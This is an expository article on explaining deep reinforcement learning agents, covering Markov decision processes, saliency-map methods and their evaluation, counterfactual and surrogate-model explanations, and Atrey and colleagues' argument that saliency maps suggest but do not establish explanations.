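# Counterfactual and surrogate-model explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents, and the limits of saliency maps

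## What a deep reinforcement learning agent computes, and what it means to explain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the agent's input into an action. These agents play video games, and researchers are developing others for driving and planning medical treatment. Their networks have so many parameters that nobody can tell why an agent acted by reading them. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of other ways to explain an agent's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

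### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$.
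- $R$ gives the reward.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next, so the earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible, that is, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

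With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the return the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ now and carries on with its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

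$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action, called its Q-value, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Q-learning, a widely used training method, moves its old estimate of the Q-value slightly towards this sum after each step. An agent with good Q-values can act simply by taking the action with the highest one.

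Other agents do without Q-values when they choose. The policy network that Olson and colleagues study ends in a layer with one raw score per action, a logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A Q-value is a forecast of reward and has meaning on its own, whereas logits matter only relative to one another, since adding 5 to all of them doesn't change any probability. The agent's choice likewise depends only on how its Q-values compare. If an edit to the input raises all of them equally, the agent's forecast changes but its action doesn't. So the parts of the input that affect a network's output can differ from the parts that affect its choice.

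### The game and the picture of the game

The best-known example of such an agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network's only input is pictures of the screen, with no description of the rules or list of objects. Mnih and colleagues converted each 210 by 160 colour picture to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four, which gives 28,224 input numbers. The network outputs one Q-value for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

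The emulator, the program that imitates the console, stores the game state, which includes where everything is, the score and the lives left. It draws each frame from that state, and the network receives only the frames. Two different game states can produce the same frame. For instance, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that stacking several recent frames lets the network infer motion that one frame hides. The stack still covers only a short stretch of play. The agent usually picks an action only on every fourth frame of the game and repeats it in between, so the four stacked frames cover 16 game frames, by the count in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

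The frames an agent receives can omit objects that are in the game state. In Space Invaders, the enemy lasers blink, and Mnih and colleagues noticed that an agent looking at every fourth frame would never receive one with a laser in it, because the blinking coincided with the skipped frames. The lasers could still destroy the ship, so Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game only.

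Many papers use "state" for both the image an agent receives and the underlying state of the game. Olson and colleagues, for example, define a state as the raw game image. The difference matters when explaining an agent's behavior. To test what would happen without a certain alien, an investigator can paint over its pixels, or delete it from the game state and let the emulator draw a new frame. Painting may produce an image that the game never draws, and a network's response to such an image may be poor evidence of how it plays.

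A toy agent makes these ideas easier to check by hand. It is an invented illustration: nobody trained it and it plays no real game. It reads two numbers. The first, $d$, is the alien's column offset from the ship, from −3 to 3. The second, $b$, is 1 if a bullet is overhead and 0 otherwise. The agent shoots if

$$2 - |d| - 3b > 0$$

and otherwise dodges. The score on the left takes these values in the 14 possible states:

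| | $d=-3$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $2$ | $3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $b=1$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The agent shoots in three of them, and in each the alien is at most one column away and no bullet is overhead. Unlike an Atari agent, it reads the game state directly, so the picture shows the same state the agent reads.

### Where an agent differs from an image classifier

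Researchers first developed most explanation methods for classifiers, such as networks that label a photograph "cat". An agent resembles a classifier in that it takes in numbers and produces one of a few outputs, so researchers could apply saliency maps to agents almost unchanged. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, accept this similarity but argue that agents differ from classifiers in several ways.

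An agent makes a sequence of choices. In one example, an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, and crossing icy squares occasionally brings a large penalty. If the agent goes right, the reason may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago, that the blue lock lies in that direction, or that it prefers the fast route over the ice to the safe one around it. None of these reasons is a region of the current image in the way that an ear is a region of a cat photograph.

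This argument needs some care with agents like DQN, whose network receives four frames and has no other memory. The network cannot remember the key, so the earlier event can affect its choice only if it left a trace in those frames, such as a key icon in a corner. A preference for speed over safety must be in the network's weights, as a result of training. There are therefore two things to explain: how the network responds to this input, and why training produced a network that responds that way. Methods for explaining single choices mostly address the first.

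Feedback on an action may also arrive only after thousands of time steps, as Mnih and colleagues point out. A high Q-value can therefore depend on a reward far in the future that no frame yet shows, so a highlighted region of the screen is at best a clue to that reward.

Classifiers and agents also learn from different data. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, which supply a right answer for each picture and a large stock of realistic pictures. Explanation methods use that stock, for instance when they search for a realistic picture with a different label. An agent learns from its own play and has neither. Gajcin, in an interview for AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), said one could record the agent's games and search those, but warned that the recordings would be unlikely to contain cases in which the agent had a different goal.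 They would also contain few examples of situations the agent seldom reaches, which may be where its faults are.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose someone stops a game to ask about the action the agent has just taken. The query state is the situation in which the agent chose that action. What counts as an explanation depends on what the person asks.

A saliency map is a heat map over the input that shows how strongly each part affects the network's output. Olson and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by Atrey and colleagues, who found that people can draw wrong conclusions about an agent from these maps alone.

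A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise. It presents a counterfactual state, one close to the query state but where the agent chooses another action. For example, the toy agent shoots at $d=1$, $b=0$, and one such counterfactual state is $d=2$, $b=0$.

A surrogate model is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the agent. The rule "shoot if no bullet is overhead and the alien is at most one column away" is a perfect surrogate for the toy agent because it reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. Saulières lists 34 works that build surrogates of a policy, and says that counterfactual explanations remain under-represented in the field.

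Saliency maps and counterfactual states are usually local explanations, which concern one decision in one situation. A surrogate of the whole policy is a global explanation, but a reader can also get a local one by following the branch of the tree that applies to a given case. Counterfactuals can also be global. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines a global necessary reason for a decision as a set of feature values without which a classifier never makes that decision. If we treat the toy agent as a classifier with two classes, "no bullet overhead" is such a reason for shooting. Dodging has none, because no value of $d$ or $b$ is common to all eleven states in which the agent dodges. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return a non-empty global necessary reason for every decision of every classifier. They classify nearly all existing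 methods as local.

An explanation can also convince people and be wrong. It is faithful if it names what drives the agent's choice, however sensible it sounds. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) ties faithfulness to causal necessity, meaning that if an explanation credits some part of the input, the prediction should have been different without that part. This criterion is useful because it can be tested. For example, the toy agent dodges at $d=3$, $b=1$, and a spectator would say that it dodges because of the bullet. But removing the bullet only raises the score from −4 to −1, so the agent still dodges and the spectator's explanation fails the test.

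But the test is a bit too strict here. If we move the alien directly overhead and leave the bullet in place, the agent also dodges. Either fact is enough for dodging, so neither is necessary, and a method that changes one thing at a time would detect neither. Redundant causes like these are not unusual in a game with a crowded screen. A negative result from a one-at-a-time test is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

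### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word has two technical meanings, and papers on agents slide between them.

The older technical sense of "counterfactual" is causal and comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who places questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the upper two with a headache. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. Answering it requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity arises from the others and from chance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a three-step procedure that is easy to apply to a game. If an agent dodged and an alien,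 moving at random, survived, we can ask whether a shot would have hit the alien.

1. Abduction: work out from what happened which random draws must have governed the alien's moves.
2. Action: replace "dodge" with "shoot" and leave the rest alone.
3. Prediction: run the game forward again with the same random draws.

The answer to a counterfactual question depends heavily on the causal model. Two models can have the same structure and make the same predictions for every intervention, yet give different answers to the same counterfactual question.

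The other sense comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were thinking about people whom an automated system had refused a loan. Their counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different output: with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, the applicant would have received the loan. To find it for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they keep the trained model $f$ fixed and solve

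$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises an $x'$ whose output misses the target, and the distance $d$ (not the toy agent's offset) penalises an $x'$ far from the original. In practice, the method solves for $x'$ repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes would lower one above-average student's prediction to the average. The student had a previous grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have, and an exam score of 45.9. When they scaled each feature by its typical spread and added up absolute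 differences, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. The toy agent at $d=1$, $b=0$ has the same problem. It would dodge if the alien were one column further out or if a bullet were overhead. Either change alone is enough, and which one is nearer depends on how many columns we treat a bullet as equal to.

Wachter and colleagues state that they use no causal model and treat the variables as independent of one another. Their counterfactuals are still causal statements about the network. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) stresses that a model's prediction is always an effect of its input, so if the altered input produces the other action, that is a causal fact about the network. The method doesn't explain how the altered input could have come about. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method*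 (2023) compares this approach with Pearl's and reports that their answers conflict. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tries to combine the two by looking for a near input that changes the output and also respects the causal structure among the input variables, but it assumes that the equations behind the input are fully known.

Nobody knows such equations for most loan applicants, but an Atari game's emulator comes close to supplying them, because its code determines how one game state follows from another and how each frame follows from the game state. Suppose the toy game had a rule that the alien fires straight down and moves at most one column before its bullet lands. Then a bullet could never be overhead while the alien was three columns away. A nearest-input search that started from $d=3$, $b=0$ and changed only the bullet would still return this impossible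 state if the change altered the network's output.

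## How saliency maps of game-playing agents are computed and checked

Most saliency methods change something in the network's input and measure how an output responds. They differ in what they change and which output they measure, and both choices affect which parts of the screen the map highlights. A few methods instead compute the map from values inside the network, without changing the input.

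### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes by a tiny amount. The full set of these rates is the Jacobian, so maps built from it are called Jacobian saliency maps. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) took the technique from image classification and applied it to Atari agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their network is a variant of DQN that splits into two streams before the output. One stream estimates the state value $V(s)$, the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under its policy. The other estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average:

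$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Wang and colleagues draw one map per stream, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage:

$$|\nabla_s V(s)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla_s A(s, a^*)|$$

The program runs the network on the real frames, then works backwards from the output to calculate how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. It never feeds in an altered frame. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint until a car was directly ahead and steering mattered.

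A plain Q-value combines state value and action advantage in unequal parts. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, an agent trained without separating the two had an average state value of about 15, while its best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04. A saliency map of the Q-value in such a game probably shows mostly what makes the situation good, and very little of what makes one action better than another.

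The toy agent has a different problem, which is that its gradient map can be the same in two states where it takes opposite actions. Its score is $2 - |d| - 3b$, and if we let $b$ vary continuously, the gradient has magnitude 1 for the alien and 3 for the bullet. This is true both at $d=1$, $b=0$, where the score is 1 and the agent shoots, and at $d=3$, $b=0$, where the score is −1 and the agent dodges. The maps are identical because the gradient gives the slope of the score, not its sign. Adding a bullet would make the agent dodge at $d=1$ but wouldn't change its action at $d=3$, yet both maps give the bullet the same weight. A real network's gradients vary from frame to frame, but their size still doesn't show how close the agent is to switching actions.

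### Blurring and masking

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object to gradients for another reason: following one tends to lead to an image unlike any realistic frame. They make a visible change instead, by blurring a small region. Their agents have a policy, which outputs logits, and a separate estimate of the state value. For the current frame $I_t$ and a pixel position $(i,j)$, the blurred frame is

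$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame (not the advantage), $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge. If the smudge covers the ball in Pong, the network has less exact information about where the ball is. The saliency of the position for the policy is

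$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of logits and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one smudged. A second map uses the squared change in the state value. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 smudged copies of an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarge the result to full size.

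They measured logits rather than action probabilities because the maps came out sharper. But the policy depends only on the differences between logits, so a smudge that raised all six logits of a Space Invaders agent by 1 would give a saliency score of $S_\pi = 3$ without changing the policy.

Blurring the latest frame doesn't change these agents' memory, so Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory separately by shrinking its stored values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, the policy reacted most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

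Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects. Their program finds each object by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and looks for the best match. It then paints the object over in the background colour and compares the Q-value of the chosen action before and after:

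$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive $w$ marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the agent's forecast, and a negative $w$ marks a "bad" one. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually small. The method needs a template for every object that might matter, and it can only remove objects that are on the screen. If the toy agent shoots partly because no bullet is overhead, masking would miss that part of the reason, since there is no bullet to paint over.

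Masking also requires a replacement for the object, and the toy agent has no input that means "no alien". Suppose we explain its shot at $d=1$, $b=0$ and treat its score as the Q-value of shooting. If we replace the alien's offset with 0, as a programmer might, we put the alien directly overhead. The score rises from 1 to 2, and $w=-1$ makes the alien a bad object. If we replace the offset with 3, the score falls to −1, and $w=2$ makes the alien a good object.

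### Scoring the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that both kinds of map highlight things unrelated to the action being explained. Their example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. The Q-value of the bishop move therefore drops, and existing methods highlight the queen. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would only make a different bishop move more attractive.

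Their score, SARFA, has a part for each of these cases. For the queen, they turn the Q-values into relative ones with a softmax:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ the altered state. A change that moves all Q-values equally gives $\Delta p = 0$. For the pawn, they take a softmax over the remaining actions only and measure how far that distribution shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they match. The saliency $S$ is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

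$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

So $S$ is high only if the change hurts the chosen action and leaves the others in roughly the same relation to one another.

This works better than the gradient on the toy agent. We can give shooting a Q-value equal to the score and dodging a Q-value of 0, and treat the arrival of a bullet as the change. At $d=1$, the relative value of shooting falls from 0.73 to 0.12, so $\Delta p = 0.61$. There is only one other action, so $K$ is always 1 and $S = 0.76$. At $d=3$, the agent dodges, and a bullet raises the relative value of dodging from 0.73 to 0.98. This makes $\Delta p$ negative, so the method doesn't count the bullet as a reason for dodging.

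The treatment of the pawn is more debatable. Suppose that removing it made the other bishop move so good that Stockfish switched to that move. By the test of causal necessity, the pawn would then be part of why Stockfish played its original move, but $K$ would still lower the pawn's saliency. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the map is meant to explain why Stockfish played this move or why it preferred this move to the other one, since those questions can have different answers.

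*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes VisionMask, a separate explainer that outputs one map per available action, with values near 1 for the pixels that contribute most to that action.

### Maps from inside the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation alters no pixels. It starts from an output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares in turn, until every pixel has one. In its simplest form, a neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$ and connections of weight $w_{ij}$ to the neurons $j$ above it receives

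$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Each neuron divides its share among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For the toy agent, this splits the score into its terms. At $d=1$, $b=0$ the score of 1 consists of 2 from the constant, −1 from the alien and 0 from the bullet. In the same state, the gradient for the bullet was 3. Both numbers are correct, because the gradient measures the effect a bullet would have, while relevance propagation measures what the bullet input contributes now.

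Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to an agent playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Early in a game, almost all the relevance was on the ball. Later, some relevance stayed on the area above the wall even while the ball was below it. They interpreted this as a strategy of getting the ball above the wall.

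Researchers can also build the map into the agent. An attention module gives each region of the frame a weight and multiplies the region's features by it before passing them on. The network learns these weights along with its other parameters, and they serve as the map. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added such a module to a standard Atari network and got similar game scores. A second design produced higher-quality maps but slightly lower scores. The weights show how strongly the network passes on each region's features, but not how those features affect its choice of action. A region with a large weight may affect all actions equally, and a single set of weights can't show which action a region favours.

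### Randomising the weights

Different methods give different maps of the same agent, so it isn't clear which to believe. The most direct check is to build an agent whose decisions depend on a known part of the image. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the move an expert agent would most likely make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly in all three games tested. This is good evidence that blur maps can detect a strong, planted dependence. Other checks are indirect, because nobody knows what an ordinary agent's decisions depend on.

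Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if replacing them with random numbers hardly changes a saliency map, the map can't be showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by randomizing the weights either in a cascade, which adds one more layer at a time, or in a single layer while keeping the rest. A second test retrains the model on shuffled labels, but it has no direct counterpart for agents, since they learn without labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, which uses a modified gradient, is one of the methods whose maps turned out not to depend on the weights. Such maps can look convincing simply because they trace the edges in the picture.

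*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found, however, that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task, so a method that fails on one task may pass on another. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was clear which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

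A good result proves even less. If we replace the 3 in the toy agent's formula with a random number, the gradient for the bullet changes to match. The gradient map therefore passes the test perfectly, even though it is the same whether the agent shoots or dodges.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the cascade test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states per game. They compared the blur method and Puri's score with three methods from image classification:

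- Occlusion covers one square patch at a time with a flat colour and measures the Q-value of the chosen action.
- RISE covers random parts of the frame many times over, and scores a pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME cuts the frame into segments, deletes combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from which segments remain.

Most of the maps changed substantially as the weights became random, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer, which affects the decision most directly. Huber and colleagues then changed one part of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made little difference. Measuring only the chosen action, instead of all the logits together, greatly increased the dependence on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the blur method and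 shows that the problem is the output it measures rather than the blur. LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, probably because its segments have the same hard edges whatever the weights are.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A second set of checks tests a map's ranking of the pixels. In a deletion test, the investigator removes pixels starting with the most salient, and the output for the original choice should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the investigator starts with a fully covered frame and reveals the most salient pixels first, and the output should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the curve of output against the number of pixels removed or revealed. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

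Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is too close to the way these maps are made in the first place. They uncovered 84 pixels per step, about 1.2% of the frame. They covered the frame in two ways, with black or with random pixels, and measured two outputs. The Q-value, divided by its value for the intact frame, stands for the state value, and the advantage stands for the preference for the chosen action. Here are the mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

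| Map | State value, black | State value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Puri's score, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Puri's score, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus's blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
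| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches does very well when the test also uses black, but worse than a random map when the test uses random pixels. Grey patches show the opposite pattern. Puri's score shows the same reversal for the advantage. Each map seems to show mainly how the agent reacts to one way of damaging the frame. Blurring was meant to add as little new information as possible, but it was no more neutral than a flat colour.

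The best method also depended on the output being explained, with occlusion generally best for the state value and Puri's score for the advantage. In the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, Puri's score never highlighted the on-screen points total, whereas the other methods regularly did. That fits the purpose of Puri's score, since the points total indicates how well the game is going but not which way to move. Most of this did not hold for Breakout, where LIME was ahead on most measures.

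The scores behind these averages vary widely. The 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2 across the 1,000 states. Careless settings can't explain the poor results. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of parameters and picked those that did best on the insertion test itself, subject to a limit of three seconds per map, so the table is closer to a best case than a typical one.

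### What to put in place of a pixel

Replacement pixels also cause problems outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used deletion tests to compare six saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Lower scores are better in these tests. When black replaced the deleted parts, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as deleting parts at random (0.355). The paper then tested the same maps of the same network with attention masking, which drops a part of the image from the network's calculation without putting anything in its place. With masking, all six methods beat random deletion, scoring between 0.336 and 0.417 compared with 0.512.

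Poolpol and colleagues blame the black pixels, which were far outside the range of brightness in the scans. The network's confidence collapses when any part of a scan is blacked out. The two best methods also swapped places when the replacement pixels changed, but the differences between them were too small to mean much. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and nobody has shown that the numbers hold for agents. The remedy, attention masking, is also hard to apply to a DQN, because it needs a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as separate patches, and a DQN is not one. Anyone who checks a DQN by removing parts of the image therefore still has to choose replacement pixels.

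Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, give a further reason to distrust every such choice for Atari agents. A blur or a grey square changes the pixels but not the game state, so if it covers an alien, for example, the frame no longer matches what the game would draw. Insertion tests are worse in this respect because they start from a frame that is entirely black or entirely noise. Huber and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes gave such frames a higher value than the real frame.

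Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to get something reliable out of saliency maps anyway, by comparing maps with one another and not reading them singly. They label the objects in 50 frames and use relevance propagation to compute a profile, the average relevance of each object $o$:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

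$X$ is the set of frames, and $P_o$ is the set of pixels of the object. $S$ contains the neurons of the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in $S$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. During training, Beylier and colleagues repeatedly compute the profile on the same 50 frames. The edges and colours in those frames never change, so any change in the profile must come from the weights. They also repeat their main results with gradients and perturbations, because different methods can disagree and there is no correct map to check them against.

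This removes some of the artefacts, but Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a profile still doesn't establish that the policy uses an object. They test that through the agent's behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they change the colour of the bricks and measure how well the agent plays.

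## The argument that saliency maps suggest explanations but do not establish them

A saliency map becomes an explanation only when somebody interprets it. For example, a bright patch on a gap in Breakout's wall becomes an explanation when a researcher says that the agent is aiming the ball at the gap. To study this step, Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) collected claims that other researchers had made from saliency maps, then tested three claims of the same kind by editing the game itself.

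### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers citing the work that introduced gradient (Jacobian), blur, object and attention maps. In 11 of these papers they found 46 claims about what an agent was doing:

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that infer an explanation | Claims with further experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
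| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims equate a salient region with what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also use it to explain the agent's behavior. Yang and colleagues, for example, noticed that the salient region in the racing game Enduro moved from the cars to the mileage board when 13 cars were left, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call such claims unfalsifiable because it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not mistaken the diver for an enemy.

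Eight of the claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, who did not run a separate experiment for any of them. One of these claims is that a Space Invaders agent has learned "a sophisticated aiming strategy", which their test with hint pixels doesn't show.

The three claims that researchers checked all held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also suspected that a Space Invaders agent depended on shooting from the far left. When they inverted the triangle of ships, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

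Experiments supported all three of the tested claims, but that is weak evidence for the other 43, because people seldom publish a claim that their own experiment has refuted. The three may also be unrepresentative, since they all describe a weakness in the agent, whereas many of the untested claims describe a strategy. The survey can't show that the untested claims are false either, because it measures only how often researchers checked their explanations.

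### Where a saliency method intervenes

To explain why checking is necessary, Atrey and colleagues draw a causal graph of an agent at play:

$$\text{game state} \rightarrow \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{network outputs} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

A saliency method changes the pixels without changing the game state, so the pixels then depend on both the game and the investigator. The explanations people want are about things in the game state, such as tunnels and enemies. To get from a saliency map to such an explanation, an observer has to infer what the network could have learned that would produce both the map and the agent's behaviour, meaning its actions over many frames, and there is usually more than one possible answer.

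Atrey and colleagues sort the possible interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

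Most saliency maps are made by distorting the input, and a distortion can be what the causal-modelling literature calls a "fat-hand" intervention, one meant to alter one thing that unintentionally alters others. Suppose the toy agent has a bullet overhead and an alien one column to the right ($d=1$, $b=1$). Its score is −2, so it dodges. An investigator who wants to know whether the alien's position matters moves the ship one column to the right, directly under the alien. The score rises to 2 and the agent shoots. The move also took the ship out from under the bullet, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the alien's position made the difference. With the bullet still overhead, the score would have been −1 and the agent would have kept dodging.

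Whether an intervention preserves the semantics depends on the concept. Mirroring the toy game turns $d=1$ into $d=-1$, which preserves "the alien is one column away" but not "the alien is on the right". An investigator therefore has to name the concept before choosing the edit, and Atrey and colleagues propose a template for doing so:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

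For the Breakout tunnel, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that region. The arrow is weaker than a logical implication, because the same saliency and behaviour could come from a different $R$. But the template separates what is visible on the map ($X$) and on the screen ($B$) from what the researcher has supplied ($R$).

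The test relies on the network's weights staying fixed during play. If the agent has learned $R$, the relation between $R$ and the map should therefore hold after any edit that preserves the concepts in $X$. For example, if an edit moves the tunnel, the saliency should move with it.

### Editing the game in Toybox

Such edits are hard to make in the standard Atari emulator, which exposes its memory as 1,024 unlabelled bits. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of Atari games that their group had rewritten for experiments. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes how an experimenter can pause a game at any point, export its state, change it and resume play. The program then draws the new frame as usual, so the network never receives a smudged or half-erased picture.

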